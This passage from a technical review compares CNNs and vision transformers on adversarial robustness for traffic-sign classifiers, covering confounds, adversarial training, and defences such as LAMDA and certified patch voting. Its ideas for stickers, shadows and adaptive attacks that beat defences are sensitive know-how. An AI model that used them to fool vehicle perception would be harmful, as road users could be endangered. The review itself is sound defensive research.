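By 2021 several groups had reported that transformers were more robust than CNNs. Bai and colleagues objected that the networks being compared differed in size, training data, training length and augmentation, and trained a transformer, DeiT-S, and a CNN, ResNet-50, for 100 epochs each. On clean photographs, DeiT-S was 76.8% accurate and ResNet-50 76.9%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 0.001, and to zero for both at 4/255.

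Augmentation improved ResNet-50's accuracy against textured patches by far more than that small gap. When trained with the same three augmentation methods as DeiT-S, ResNet-50 scored about one point higher. More augmentation wasn't always better, since adding MixUp (which blends two training images) to CutMix lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about nine points. Across these tests, its accuracy varied by 33 points with no change in architecture.

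Training also has a large effect on sign classifiers. MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) changed only the training losses and raised accuracy under shadows by up to 12.5 points, more than the gap between the two model families they compared.

Bai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for photographs that were unusual but not attacked, attributing DeiT-S's advantage to "self-attention-like architectures". DeiT-S still did better than the ResNet on corrupted, stylized and naturally difficult pictures after the researchers had searched for the best ResNet training recipe. Training the ResNet to imitate DeiT-S didn't close the gap.

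Two of the same researchers soon helped to undermine that conclusion. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained every network with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and added parts of the transformer's design, but not attention, to a ResNet. They split the image into squares at the start, enlarged the filters, and removed most of the activation and normalization layers.

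| Network | Accuracy, clean photographs | Corruption error (lower is better) | Accuracy, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 51.2 | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8 | 29.1% |
| ResNet with one filter per channel | 79.7% | 50.1 | 29.1% |
| The same, with 16×16 squares | 78.5% | 44.3 | 32.0% |
| The same, with squares, 11×11 filters and fewer layers | 79.4% | 42.3 | 33.0% |

Dividing the image into squares was enough to remove most of the gap in corruption error, and all three changes together put the CNN slightly ahead. The best of the four redesigned ResNets had a corruption error of 40.9. Bai and colleagues were right that the architecture mattered, but attention wasn't necessary.

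This result doesn't directly apply to attacks, because Wang, Bai and colleagues tested none. Cutting the image into squares might even make a network easier to attack, since it gives an attacker a grid to align a patch with. Still, the experiment shows that attention has to be tested separately from the other differences before it can be credited with anything. A ViT and a ResNet differ in many parts, and comparing the two complete networks doesn't show which part was responsible.

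Pinto, Torr and Dokania instead compared strong networks of each kind, each with its own usual training. Their CNNs included BiT, an enlarged ResNet, and ConvNeXt, a newer CNN that borrows much of the transformer's design but not attention. They used public versions of these networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. On a set of naturally difficult photographs, the transformer Swin-B scored 49.7%, which was 39 points above the smallest BiT but three points below ConvNeXt-B, which has almost the same number of parameters.

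The photographs favored the newer networks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues note that the creators of that test set chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so the set may be harder for ResNets by design. The same bias arises with traffic signs when researchers compute stickers using a CNN and then test them on both CNNs and vision transformers.

Across all their tests, Pinto and colleagues found "no clear winner" between transformers and CNNs. In one experiment, they tested whether attention helps a network use the whole image by joining an easy image (a handwritten digit) to a harder one (a car or a truck), where either half was enough to give the right answer. Nearly all the networks still scored over 99% when the harder half was scrambled, but nearly all fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, when the digit was scrambled. The transformers had access to both halves from the first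 layer onwards, yet they relied on the easy one just as the CNNs did. A sign classifier with attention could likewise learn to depend on one digit or one edge, and a sticker over that spot would then fool it.

Later work has mostly refined these findings. *In Transformer We Trust?* concludes that under controlled conditions CNNs can match or outperform ViTs against strong attacks such as PGD. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) summarises the earlier comparisons similarly, and adds that those studies measured performance without analysing what attention contributes.

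Other recent results favor transformers, but in tests without attacks. In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and another transformer relied more on robust features than the CNNs did, although the best CNNs can reach similar error rates. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared ViTs and ResNets that OpenAI trained on the same captioned images. The ViTs were more accurate and handled corrupted images better in six areas, including driving. Because the training data was the same, this is decent evidence that some part of the ViT's design helps against accidental damage.

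### Resolution, clean accuracy and the fit of the attack

LISA-CNN takes 32×32 images and ViT-B/16 usually takes 224×224. If a researcher applies the same ε to each network's own input, the two do not face the same attack. Suppose that a program enlarges a 32×32 crop by turning every pixel into a block of 7×7 identical ones. Let g₁ to g₄₉ be the gradients of the loss for one color in one block. An attacker who changes the enlarged image can choose a direction for each of the 49 values and raises the loss by about

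ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₄₉|)

An attacker who changes the original crop has to move all 49 together and gets only

ε|g₁ + g₂ + … + g₄₉|

The second amount is never larger than the first, and is typically a seventh of the first if the gradients have equal sizes and random signs. Real gradients in neighboring pixels tend to agree more than random signs would, so the difference will usually be smaller, but it still puts the transformer at a disadvantage. Changing the original crop for both networks and enlarging it afterwards fixes this, and is also closer to what a camera captures from a distance.

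How researchers prepare images can affect accuracy even without an attack. Pinto and colleagues ran their smallest BiT with two preprocessing methods. With one, its accuracy was 74.0% on clean photographs and 11.0% on naturally difficult ones. With the other, it was 80.1% and 26.9%. A difference like this could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better architecture.

Differences in clean accuracy are harder to remove. To make DeiT-S only as accurate as ResNet-50, Bai and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs instead of its usual 300 and dropped some of its augmentation. Pinto and colleagues object that this weakened DeiT-S considerably and makes the result less useful to someone choosing a network. With the full 300 epochs, DeiT-S reached 79.9%, compared with 78.1% for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues then compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which reached 80.2% but has twice as many parameters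 as DeiT-S. It seems that one can't match training recipe, size and accuracy all at once on photographs.

Networks with similar accuracy are easier to compare on traffic signs, because most good classifiers score between 98% and 100%. Even within that range, the more accurate network isn't always more robust. Of the eight GTSRB networks that Pavlitska and colleagues trained, CNN-STN had the highest clean accuracy, 99.4%, but it gave the attacker's label in every frame of one drive-through.

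An attack poorly suited to the network is the confound most likely to hide a transformer's weakness, as plain PGD did for DeiT-B in the patch tests by Lovisotto and colleagues. A study that relies on one simple attack, such as single-step FGSM, could favor either family. At a budget of 1/255, Benz and colleagues found that the ViT's lead was much larger under FGSM than under PGD, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that ViTs did relatively worse under FGSM. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspect the ViT's first layer, which processes each square of pixels as a unit and may make a single gradient step better coordinated across the image. The two studies used different pretrained networks and different numbers of PGD steps, so it isn't clear why they disagree.

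### Vision-language models and the limits of "it has attention"

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a question and answers in words. It connects an image encoder, usually a ViT, to a large language model. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six VLMs on GTSRB and tested them with Zhong and colleagues' shadow attack. For comparison, they trained a small ViT and YOLOv5-cls, a CNN classifier, on the same signs.

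| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, shadows | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 96.2% | 23.1% | 73.1 |
| YOLOv5-cls | 94.9% | 55.8% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-7B | 95.9% | 80.1% | 15.8 |
| MoE-LLaVA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 15.2 |
| NVILA-8B | 99.0% | 86.0% | 13.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 95.8% | 82.8% | 13.0 |
| LLaVA-13B | 97.2% | 86.5% | 10.6 |
| MobileVLM | 88.2% | 79.6% | 8.6 |

The VLMs lost 9 to 16 points, making them far more robust than either classifier, even though they had never trained on attacked images. LLaVA uses a ViT-L/14 as its image encoder, and Qwen-VL uses an even larger ViT. But the worst model in the table, which lost 73 points, is also a transformer, so the table doesn't show that attention protects a sign reader.

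The VLMs differ from ViT-small in almost everything else. Their encoders learned from huge collections of captioned images, they are many times larger, and a language model with billions of parameters produces the answer. Pretraining may plausibly explain their robustness, but it hadn't taught them to recognize German signs reliably. Before the extra training, the six models recognized between 1% and 31% of them. If pretraining helped, it probably taught the models general features that a shadow doesn't disrupt, which the later training connected to the right labels.

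Pretraining on captions doesn't protect a ViT against everything, however. The ViTs in CLIP, which learn from images and captions, are more vulnerable to random noise than ViTs that learn from labelled photographs. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) examined why. The two kinds of ViT have nearly the same architecture, but CLIP's has an extra normalization layer. Adding that layer to an ordinary ViT made it more resistant to noise, so the layer can't be the cause of CLIP's weakness.

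The attack may also have favored the VLMs. MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe using shadowed images that were new to all the models, but they don't describe searching separately for the worst shadow against each VLM. Shadows that fool a small classifier may not fool a very different kind of model, as the transfer tests showed. An attacker who could query LLaVA directly might do better than these figures suggest.

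The result for ViT-small is hard to reconcile with later work by the same group. In the 2026 comparison, also on GTSRB with shadows from the same method, ViT-B/16 beat ResNet-18 by about seven points, whereas ViT-small lost to a CNN by 33, so the two papers, each read alone, suggest opposite conclusions about transformers. The two ViTs differ in size, and the teams may have trained them or drawn the shadows differently.

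A fairer test of the role of attention would leave out the language model. OpenAI trained CLIP with both ResNet and ViT encoders on the same data. A researcher could attach the same simple sign classifier to each encoder and attack both. If the two resisted shadows equally well and ViT-small still failed, pretraining would be the likely explanation.

### What a fair test on signs would look like

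No single pair of networks can answer the question, because each pair leaves something unmatched. A small set of pairs could, if each one changed a different factor:

| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, same pretraining and augmentation | The usual CNN against the usual transformer |
| ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B | Convolution against local attention in similar modern designs |
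| ResNet with 16×16 squares and DeiT-S | Attention apart from cutting the image into squares |
| CLIP ResNet and CLIP ViT | Architecture, with the pretraining data held constant |
| One ViT with three kinds of pretraining | Pretraining, with the architecture held constant |

A comparison should include LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN only to connect its results with older papers. Bai and colleagues matched the training recipes across networks, while Pinto and colleagues used the best recipe for each network. Both approaches have drawbacks, so it would be sensible to use both. A difference that appears under only one approach is probably due to the recipe.

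Each network also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If the accuracy of one network under attack varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages over n runs has a standard error of

s · √(2/n)

If each model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, the difference between two models with a single run each has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and a gap would have to exceed about eight points to be convincing. With five runs each, that threshold falls to about four points. Without such repeats, the smaller gaps in MohajerAnsari and colleagues' comparison of four classifiers remain uncertain.

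The attacks have to suit each network. Faint changes need PGD with many steps and several restarts, applied to the original crop at a range of budgets, with a check that accuracy eventually collapses as the budget grows. Patches and stickers on a ViT need an added objective that draws the network's attention to the altered area. Shadows and light spots need a separate search on every network, with the same number of queries. Each attack should run until its success rate stops rising. The success rate of Ji and colleagues' patches was still rising on two of their four CNNs. An image should count as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack of the kind being tested.

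The researchers should then show every altered sign to all the other networks as well, so that they measure transfer in both directions.

The last step is to print the stickers and film real signs from a moving car. Each network would need its own sticker, along with two controls: the clean sign, and a plain sticker of the same size in the same place. The signs should include speed limits and not just stop signs. The number of signs and approaches matters more than the number of frames, since frames from one approach resemble one another. Suppose that stickers fool one network on a share p of approaches and another on a share q. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, a tester needs about

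7.84 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

independent approaches per network. For 60% and 40%, that comes to about 94. The printed test by MohajerAnsari and colleagues had four photographs per network, all of the same sign.

If DeiT-S were easier to fool with stickers than both ResNets in the table, and Swin-B were as easy to fool as ConvNeXt-B, attention across the whole image would be the likely cause. If the ResNet with 16×16 squares were as weak as DeiT-S, the cause would be the squares instead. If the three versions of one ViT differed from each other more than the ViT differed from a CNN, a carmaker worried about stickers would learn more from how a classifier was trained than from whether it contains a transformer.

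## Do defences change which family is harder to attack?

Defences narrow the gap between the families more often than they reverse it. On photographs, the best CNNs and transformers trained on attacked images score within two points of each other under the attack they trained for. On traffic signs, one defence helped ResNets somewhat more than transformers but didn't change which family did better under each attack. Patch attacks are the main exception, because a ViT's structure allows a defence that suits CNNs less well. Researchers have rarely tested defended sign classifiers with attacks designed to beat the defence, so the published figures probably overstate the protection.

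### Training on attacked images

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which shows a network attacked pictures while it learns. Madry and colleagues wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The sum runs over the training images x with their labels y, f_θ is the network with weights θ, and L is the loss. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most for fixed weights. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights that make this worst loss as small as possible. In practice, the training program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, then uses the attacked images to update the weights.

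Suppose one setting of the weights gives an image a loss of 0.1 when clean and 3.0 under the worst attack, while another gives 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training moves the weights towards the first setting and adversarial training towards the second, so a defended network is usually somewhat less accurate on clean images. Adversarial training is also slower, and with two PGD steps per batch, each pass through the data takes about three times as long as usual.

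In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared ViTs with ConvNeXts, modern CNNs that borrow from transformer design. They also tried replacing the first step of each network, which cuts the image into squares, with a few small convolutional layers called a ConvStem. The table shows four pairs of similarly sized networks, with both networks in each pair trained by the same group. Bai and colleagues trained the first pair, another group trained ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, and Singh and colleagues trained the two ConvStem pairs. All the networks were trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel and tested with AutoAttack on 5,000 photographs.

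| Network | Parameters | No attack | Per-pixel budget 4/255 | ℓ2 budget 2 | ℓ1 budget 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.0M | 67.4% | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S | 22.1M | 66.6% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 28.6M | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 22.8M | 72.6% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6M | 76.0% | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
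| Swin-B | 87.7M | 76.2% | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 88.8M | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B + ConvStem | 87.1M | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The two families are almost equally accurate under the attack they were trained to resist. Swin-B correctly classifies 17 more of the 5,000 photographs than ConvNeXt-B. Bai and colleagues found that, after ordinary training, AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced the accuracy of both a ResNet-50 and a transformer to zero, so nearly all the accuracy in that column comes from the defence, and both families gain about equally.

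The training recipe mattered more than the family. With a basic recipe and no ConvStem, ConvNeXt-T kept 37.1% and ViT-S kept 31.8%. Singh and colleagues then added the ConvStem, started from normally trained weights, used heavy augmentation and trained for 300 epochs instead of 50. ConvNeXt-T gained about 12 points and ViT-S about 16, which cut the gap from 5.3 points to 1.4. With only the ConvStem and normally trained starting weights, ViT-S led by 44.3% to 42.2%.

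The last two columns show accuracy against kinds of change the networks weren't trained to resist. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes, and an ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. Both let an attacker concentrate the change in a few places. The transformer did better in every pair, sometimes by a wide margin. The CNN's design also matters, since adding a ConvStem to ConvNeXt-T raised its ℓ1 accuracy from 14.9% to 24.5%.

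The ℓ1 column doesn't show that adversarial training repairs a ViT's weakness to patches such as stickers, because the attacks it tests are too small. An ℓ1 budget of 75 can turn only 25 pixels from black to white, while each square that a ViT-B/16 divides an image into has 256 pixels. In the patch tests by Fu and colleagues, the undefended transformer also beat the ResNet at about 25 changed pixels, and fell behind only at about 250.

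A team building a robust sign classifier would probably start from a robust ImageNet network and adapt it. Singh and colleagues did this for three datasets, using an attack budget of 8/255. They compared a CNN, ConvNeXt-T, with published results for XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions. On flower photographs, accuracy under attack was 50.9% for the CNN and 47.9% for the transformer. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. None of the datasets contained signs, but the results give little reason to expect a large advantage for either family after adaptation.

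### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

RobustBench ranks defended networks by their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. CNNs hold most of the top places, and the highest-ranked transformer, an XCiT, is 44th. The table lists a few entries. The parameter counts for the CNNs are based on their standard layouts, and the count for XCiT-L12 is that of its ImageNet version.

| Rank | Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Robust accuracy |
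|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 366M | 300 million | 73.7% |
| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | about 36M | 20 million | 67.7% |
| 37 | PreActResNet-18 | about 11M | 100 million | 58.5% |
| 40 | WideResNet-34-10 | about 46M | none listed | 57.8% |
| 44 | XCiT-L12 | about 104M | none listed | 57.6% |
| 82 | PreActResNet-18 | about 11M | none listed | 43.2% |

The two PreActResNet-18 entries share an architecture but are 45 places and 15 points apart. The better one was trained on 100 million extra pictures from a generative model, while the other used a method designed for speed. XCiT-L12 was trained without generated pictures, and its score is close to that of a WideResNet from the same year that was also trained without them. Its low rank therefore reflects how researchers trained it more than its use of attention. A WideResNet also ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, with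 42.7%.

The images are only 32×32 pixels, which may also favor CNNs. Singh and colleagues remark that transformers that compete well on ImageNet "hardly work" on CIFAR-10. Traffic sign crops are often just as small.

The leaderboard also shows how much an adaptive attack can change a result. One WideResNet with an unusual final block scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, but only 64.2% when testers added attacks computed on the network it was built from. A DenseNet with an unusual activation function fell from 18.5% to 7.4% under a search with more restarts. These drops are larger than most of the differences between CNNs and transformers in the ImageNet table.

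*RobustBench* tries to limit this problem by excluding defences that use randomness, block gradients or run an optimisation for each picture, because these often make attacks harder to compute without making the network much more robust. It argues that AutoAttack is usually accurate enough for the ordinary networks that remain. The ImageNet comparison used such networks, so its results are more trustworthy than those of most sign defences, even though nobody designed a separate attack for each network.

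Adversarial training can also make a classifier less accurate in fog, a common condition for a sign reader. In an example from the project's documentation, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly in the thickest simulated fog, while an adversarially trained one classified 31.1% correctly. Adversarial training still helps on average across all the corruptions in that test set. The example includes only CNNs, so it doesn't show whether a transformer would lose as much accuracy.

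### HACTNet and its 52.8%

For traffic signs, a figure of 52.8% robust accuracy at 8/255 comes from Devgan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Lightweight CNN-Transformer Fusion*. Their network, HACTNet, combines a small CNN with a transformer. At each position in the feature map, it blends the two sets of features:

F = α · F_CNN + (1 − α) · F_transformer

The network computes a weight α between 0 and 1 from the image. When α is close to 1, the CNN's features dominate. The table shows accuracy on GTSRB under PGD.

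| Budget | HACTNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.43% | 98.79% | 98.65% |
| 2/255 | 88.1% | 83.4% | 79.2% |
| 4/255 | 74.3% | 66.7% | 63.5% |
| 8/255 | 52.8% | 41.9% | 38.3% |

HACTNet's training data included images altered with FGSM, which is a simple form of adversarial training. Devgan and colleagues say that all the networks they compared used the same training setup. If so, this is a rare test of a defended CNN and a defended ViT on signs at moderate attack budgets, and the CNN scored three to four points higher each time.

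The comparison has several weaknesses. Devgan and colleagues resized the signs to 64×64 pixels. If ViT-B/16 received them at that size, it split each sign into only 16 squares instead of its usual 196. The paper gives no PGD results for HACTNet trained without the FGSM images, so we can't tell how much of its 11-point lead over ResNet-50 comes from the design and how much from the training. The paper's figures for HACTNet are also inconsistent. The main results list 7.9 million parameters and 99.43% accuracy, but the experiment that removes one component at a time lists 2.0 million and 94.3% for the complete network.

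The attack may also have been weak. In an earlier study, an undefended Swin-T classified only 7.8% of GTSRB signs correctly under attack, at a budget that was probably 1/255. Here ViT-B/16 classified 79.2% correctly at twice that budget. Adversarial training could explain much of the difference, but so could a PGD attack with too few steps. Devgan and colleagues don't report the number of steps, the step size or any restarts, and they don't check whether accuracy collapses at larger budgets.

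The HACTNet paper also describes no adaptive attack. An obvious one would manipulate α as well as the final answer, pushing the network to rely on whichever set of features the attacker has damaged more. This would resemble the attacks that capture a ViT's attention. Until someone tries it, 52.8% is best read as an upper limit on HACTNet's robust accuracy.

### Teaching a classifier with descriptions of signs

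LAMDA, the defence proposed by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, uses no attacked images. It assumes that a network will be harder to attack if its features match how people describe a sign. Before training, a vision-language model writes a sentence describing each sign's appearance, such as "Red sign with white bar; no entry." A text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors, which LAMDA averages to get one vector per class. It does the same with the class names.

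The classifier then trains on clean signs with three losses:

L = L_CE + λ · L_align + μ · L_proto

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss. For L_align, a small extra network converts the image features into the same kind of vector as the text. This loss is low when the image's vector is close to the vector for the correct sign's description and far from the others. L_proto softens the training target, so a wrong answer is penalised less if its name is similar to the correct sign's name. The weights λ and μ are both 1 in the main results. After training, LAMDA discards the text vectors and the extra network, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

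The table shows how many percentage points LAMDA added to each network's accuracy on signs altered to fool other CNNs.

| Dataset and attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, shadow | +12.5 | +9.3 | +3.3 | +8.2 |
| GTSRB, light | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +4.3 |
| GTSRB, RP2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| LISA, shadow | +4.7 | +6.5 | +4.5 | +10.2 |
| LISA, light | +2.4 | +13.2 | +11.3 | +1.5 |
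| LISA, RP2 | +3.6 | +7.9 | +2.1 | +2.8 |

The ResNets' average gain was larger than the transformers' in five of the six rows. The largest difference was on GTSRB shadows, where the ResNets gained 10.9 points and the transformers 5.8. About four points of the ResNets' gain came from classifying clean signs more accurately. Without the improvement on clean signs, the ResNets gained about 6.9 points and the transformers about 5.0.

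LAMDA didn't change which family was ahead in any row. On GTSRB shadows, the transformers' average lead shrank from 10.6 points to 5.5. On LISA stickers, the ResNets' lead grew from 5.8 points to 9.1. The order of individual networks did change on GTSRB shadows, where ViT-B/16 overtook Swin-T, which had been the best of the four. With LAMDA, ViT-B/16 reached 76.3%, Swin-T 74.4% and ResNet-18 73.9%.

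The meaning of the text seems to matter, at least for one CNN. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced the descriptions and names with irrelevant text, ResNet-18's accuracy on GTSRB shadows was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training. They ran this control only on ResNet-18, so it isn't clear whether transformers depend on the text in the same way.

LAMDA also raised correct readings of the printed speed limit sign from 6 to 12 out of 16. As in the digital tests, the researchers didn't compute the attacks on the defended networks. An attacker with access to a LAMDA classifier could run PGD on it directly, since the finished network is an ordinary ResNet or transformer. LAMDA has not been tested this way. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also left adversarial training out of their comparison because they wanted only methods that train on clean images.

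### Simple defences can hurt one family more

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also tested nine simpler defences. Some of them affected the families very differently, as these changes in accuracy show:

| Defence and test | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, GTSRB shadow | −3.7 | −7.1 | −11.7 | −18.7 |
| Label smoothing, LISA shadow | +4.4 | +1.7 | −3.3 | −37.8 |
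| Dropout, GTSRB shadow | −8.3 | −6.9 | −10.1 | −20.2 |
| JPEG compression, GTSRB RP2 | +8.7 | +4.6 | −9.0 | −0.8 |
| Fewer brightness levels, GTSRB RP2 | −4.7 | −2.7 | +4.2 | +9.0 |
| Fewer brightness levels, LISA RP2 | +1.5 | +2.0 | −0.7 | −6.0 |

Label smoothing trains a network to be less certain, for example by aiming for 90% confidence in the correct class instead of 100%. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Both hurt ViT-B/16 far more than the ResNets. On LISA, label smoothing lowered the ViT's accuracy by less than one point on clean signs but by almost 38 points under shadows, so testing only on clean signs would have missed the damage.

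MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained every method on the same schedule, which may partly explain these results. Singh and colleagues found that heavy augmentation did little to improve a ViT's robustness to the attack it was trained against until they also trained it for longer. A ViT may also need longer training to benefit from label smoothing or dropout.

The results for reduced brightness levels are a reason to doubt that architecture explains such differences. On GTSRB, this defence helped both transformers against stickers and hurt both ResNets, but on LISA it did the opposite. If attention were responsible, the pattern should not reverse when the dataset changes.

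### Limiting what one patch can do

Two defences against patches make direct use of the transformer's structure. The first is smoothed attention, in which Gu and colleagues set the attention temperature T above 1. With z for the attention scores, the formula is:

weight of token j = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

The defence smooths attention scores, which CNNs don't have, so only transformers can benefit. It made DeiT and LeViT harder to fool and rarely reduced clean accuracy. It helped Swin very little, which would make sense if Swin's small windows already limit what a patch can reach.

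Gu and colleagues describe no attack designed to defeat the defence, but an attacker might do so by raising the patch's score further. In the earlier example, T = 2 cut the patch's share of the attention from 85% to 14%. If the attacker could double the patch's lead in score from 7 to 14, dividing by T would bring the lead back to 7 and the share back to 85%. Whether a patch can reach such a score depends on the network. The attack of Lovisotto and colleagues, which raises the scores before softmax, would be a good way to test this.

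The second defence offers a guarantee. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) classify many partial views of a picture and take a vote among the results. A simplified version divides a 224-pixel-wide sign into 14 vertical strips, each 16 pixels wide, and classifies each strip with the rest of the sign hidden. A patch up to 16 pixels wide can touch at most two strips, so the other 12 votes can't change.

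| Votes without a patch | Worst case after two votes change | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop 10, speed limit 3, yield 1 | Stop 8, speed limit 5, yield 1 | Yes |
| Stop 8, speed limit 5, yield 1 | Stop 6, speed limit 7, yield 1 | No |

A changed vote can cut the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and its rival may gain it. If a patch can touch k strips, the winner needs a lead of more than 2k votes to guarantee that the patch can't change the result. A patch 31 pixels wide can touch three strips, so the lead must be at least seven. The first sign in the table has a lead of seven, so its result is guaranteed. The second sign is classified correctly without a patch, but its lead is too small for the guarantee.

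A ViT suits this method because it can drop the tokens of hidden squares, whereas a CNN normally has to process the blank area too. Salman and colleagues report that ViTs greatly improved the guarantees over earlier versions of the method, while accuracy on unaltered pictures was similar to that of ordinary networks. Their version is up to about a hundred times faster than earlier ones, but still takes two to five times as long as a regular ResNet. If a ResNet could read 30 signs a second, the defended ViT would read 6 to 15, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 1 to 2.3 metres between readings.

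This is the only defence here that needs no test against adaptive attacks. The guarantee follows from counting votes, so it covers every pattern an attacker could put in the patch, even one designed with full knowledge of the network. On this measure, defence may turn the ViT's weakness to small patches into an advantage.

However, the guarantee could be harder to obtain for traffic signs. A 30 sign and an 80 sign differ only in the first digit, so only the strips that show that digit help to distinguish them. If four of the 14 strips show it and the votes from the other ten are guesses, the correct speed will rarely win by enough votes. The guarantee also covers only a patch of limited width. The printed RP2 pattern of MohajerAnsari and colleagues consisted of two horizontal bars, and a bar across the whole sign touches all 14 vertical strips. Horizontal strips would handle a single thin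 bar better, but a tall sticker would touch most of them, and a large shadow could cross most of the strips in either direction.
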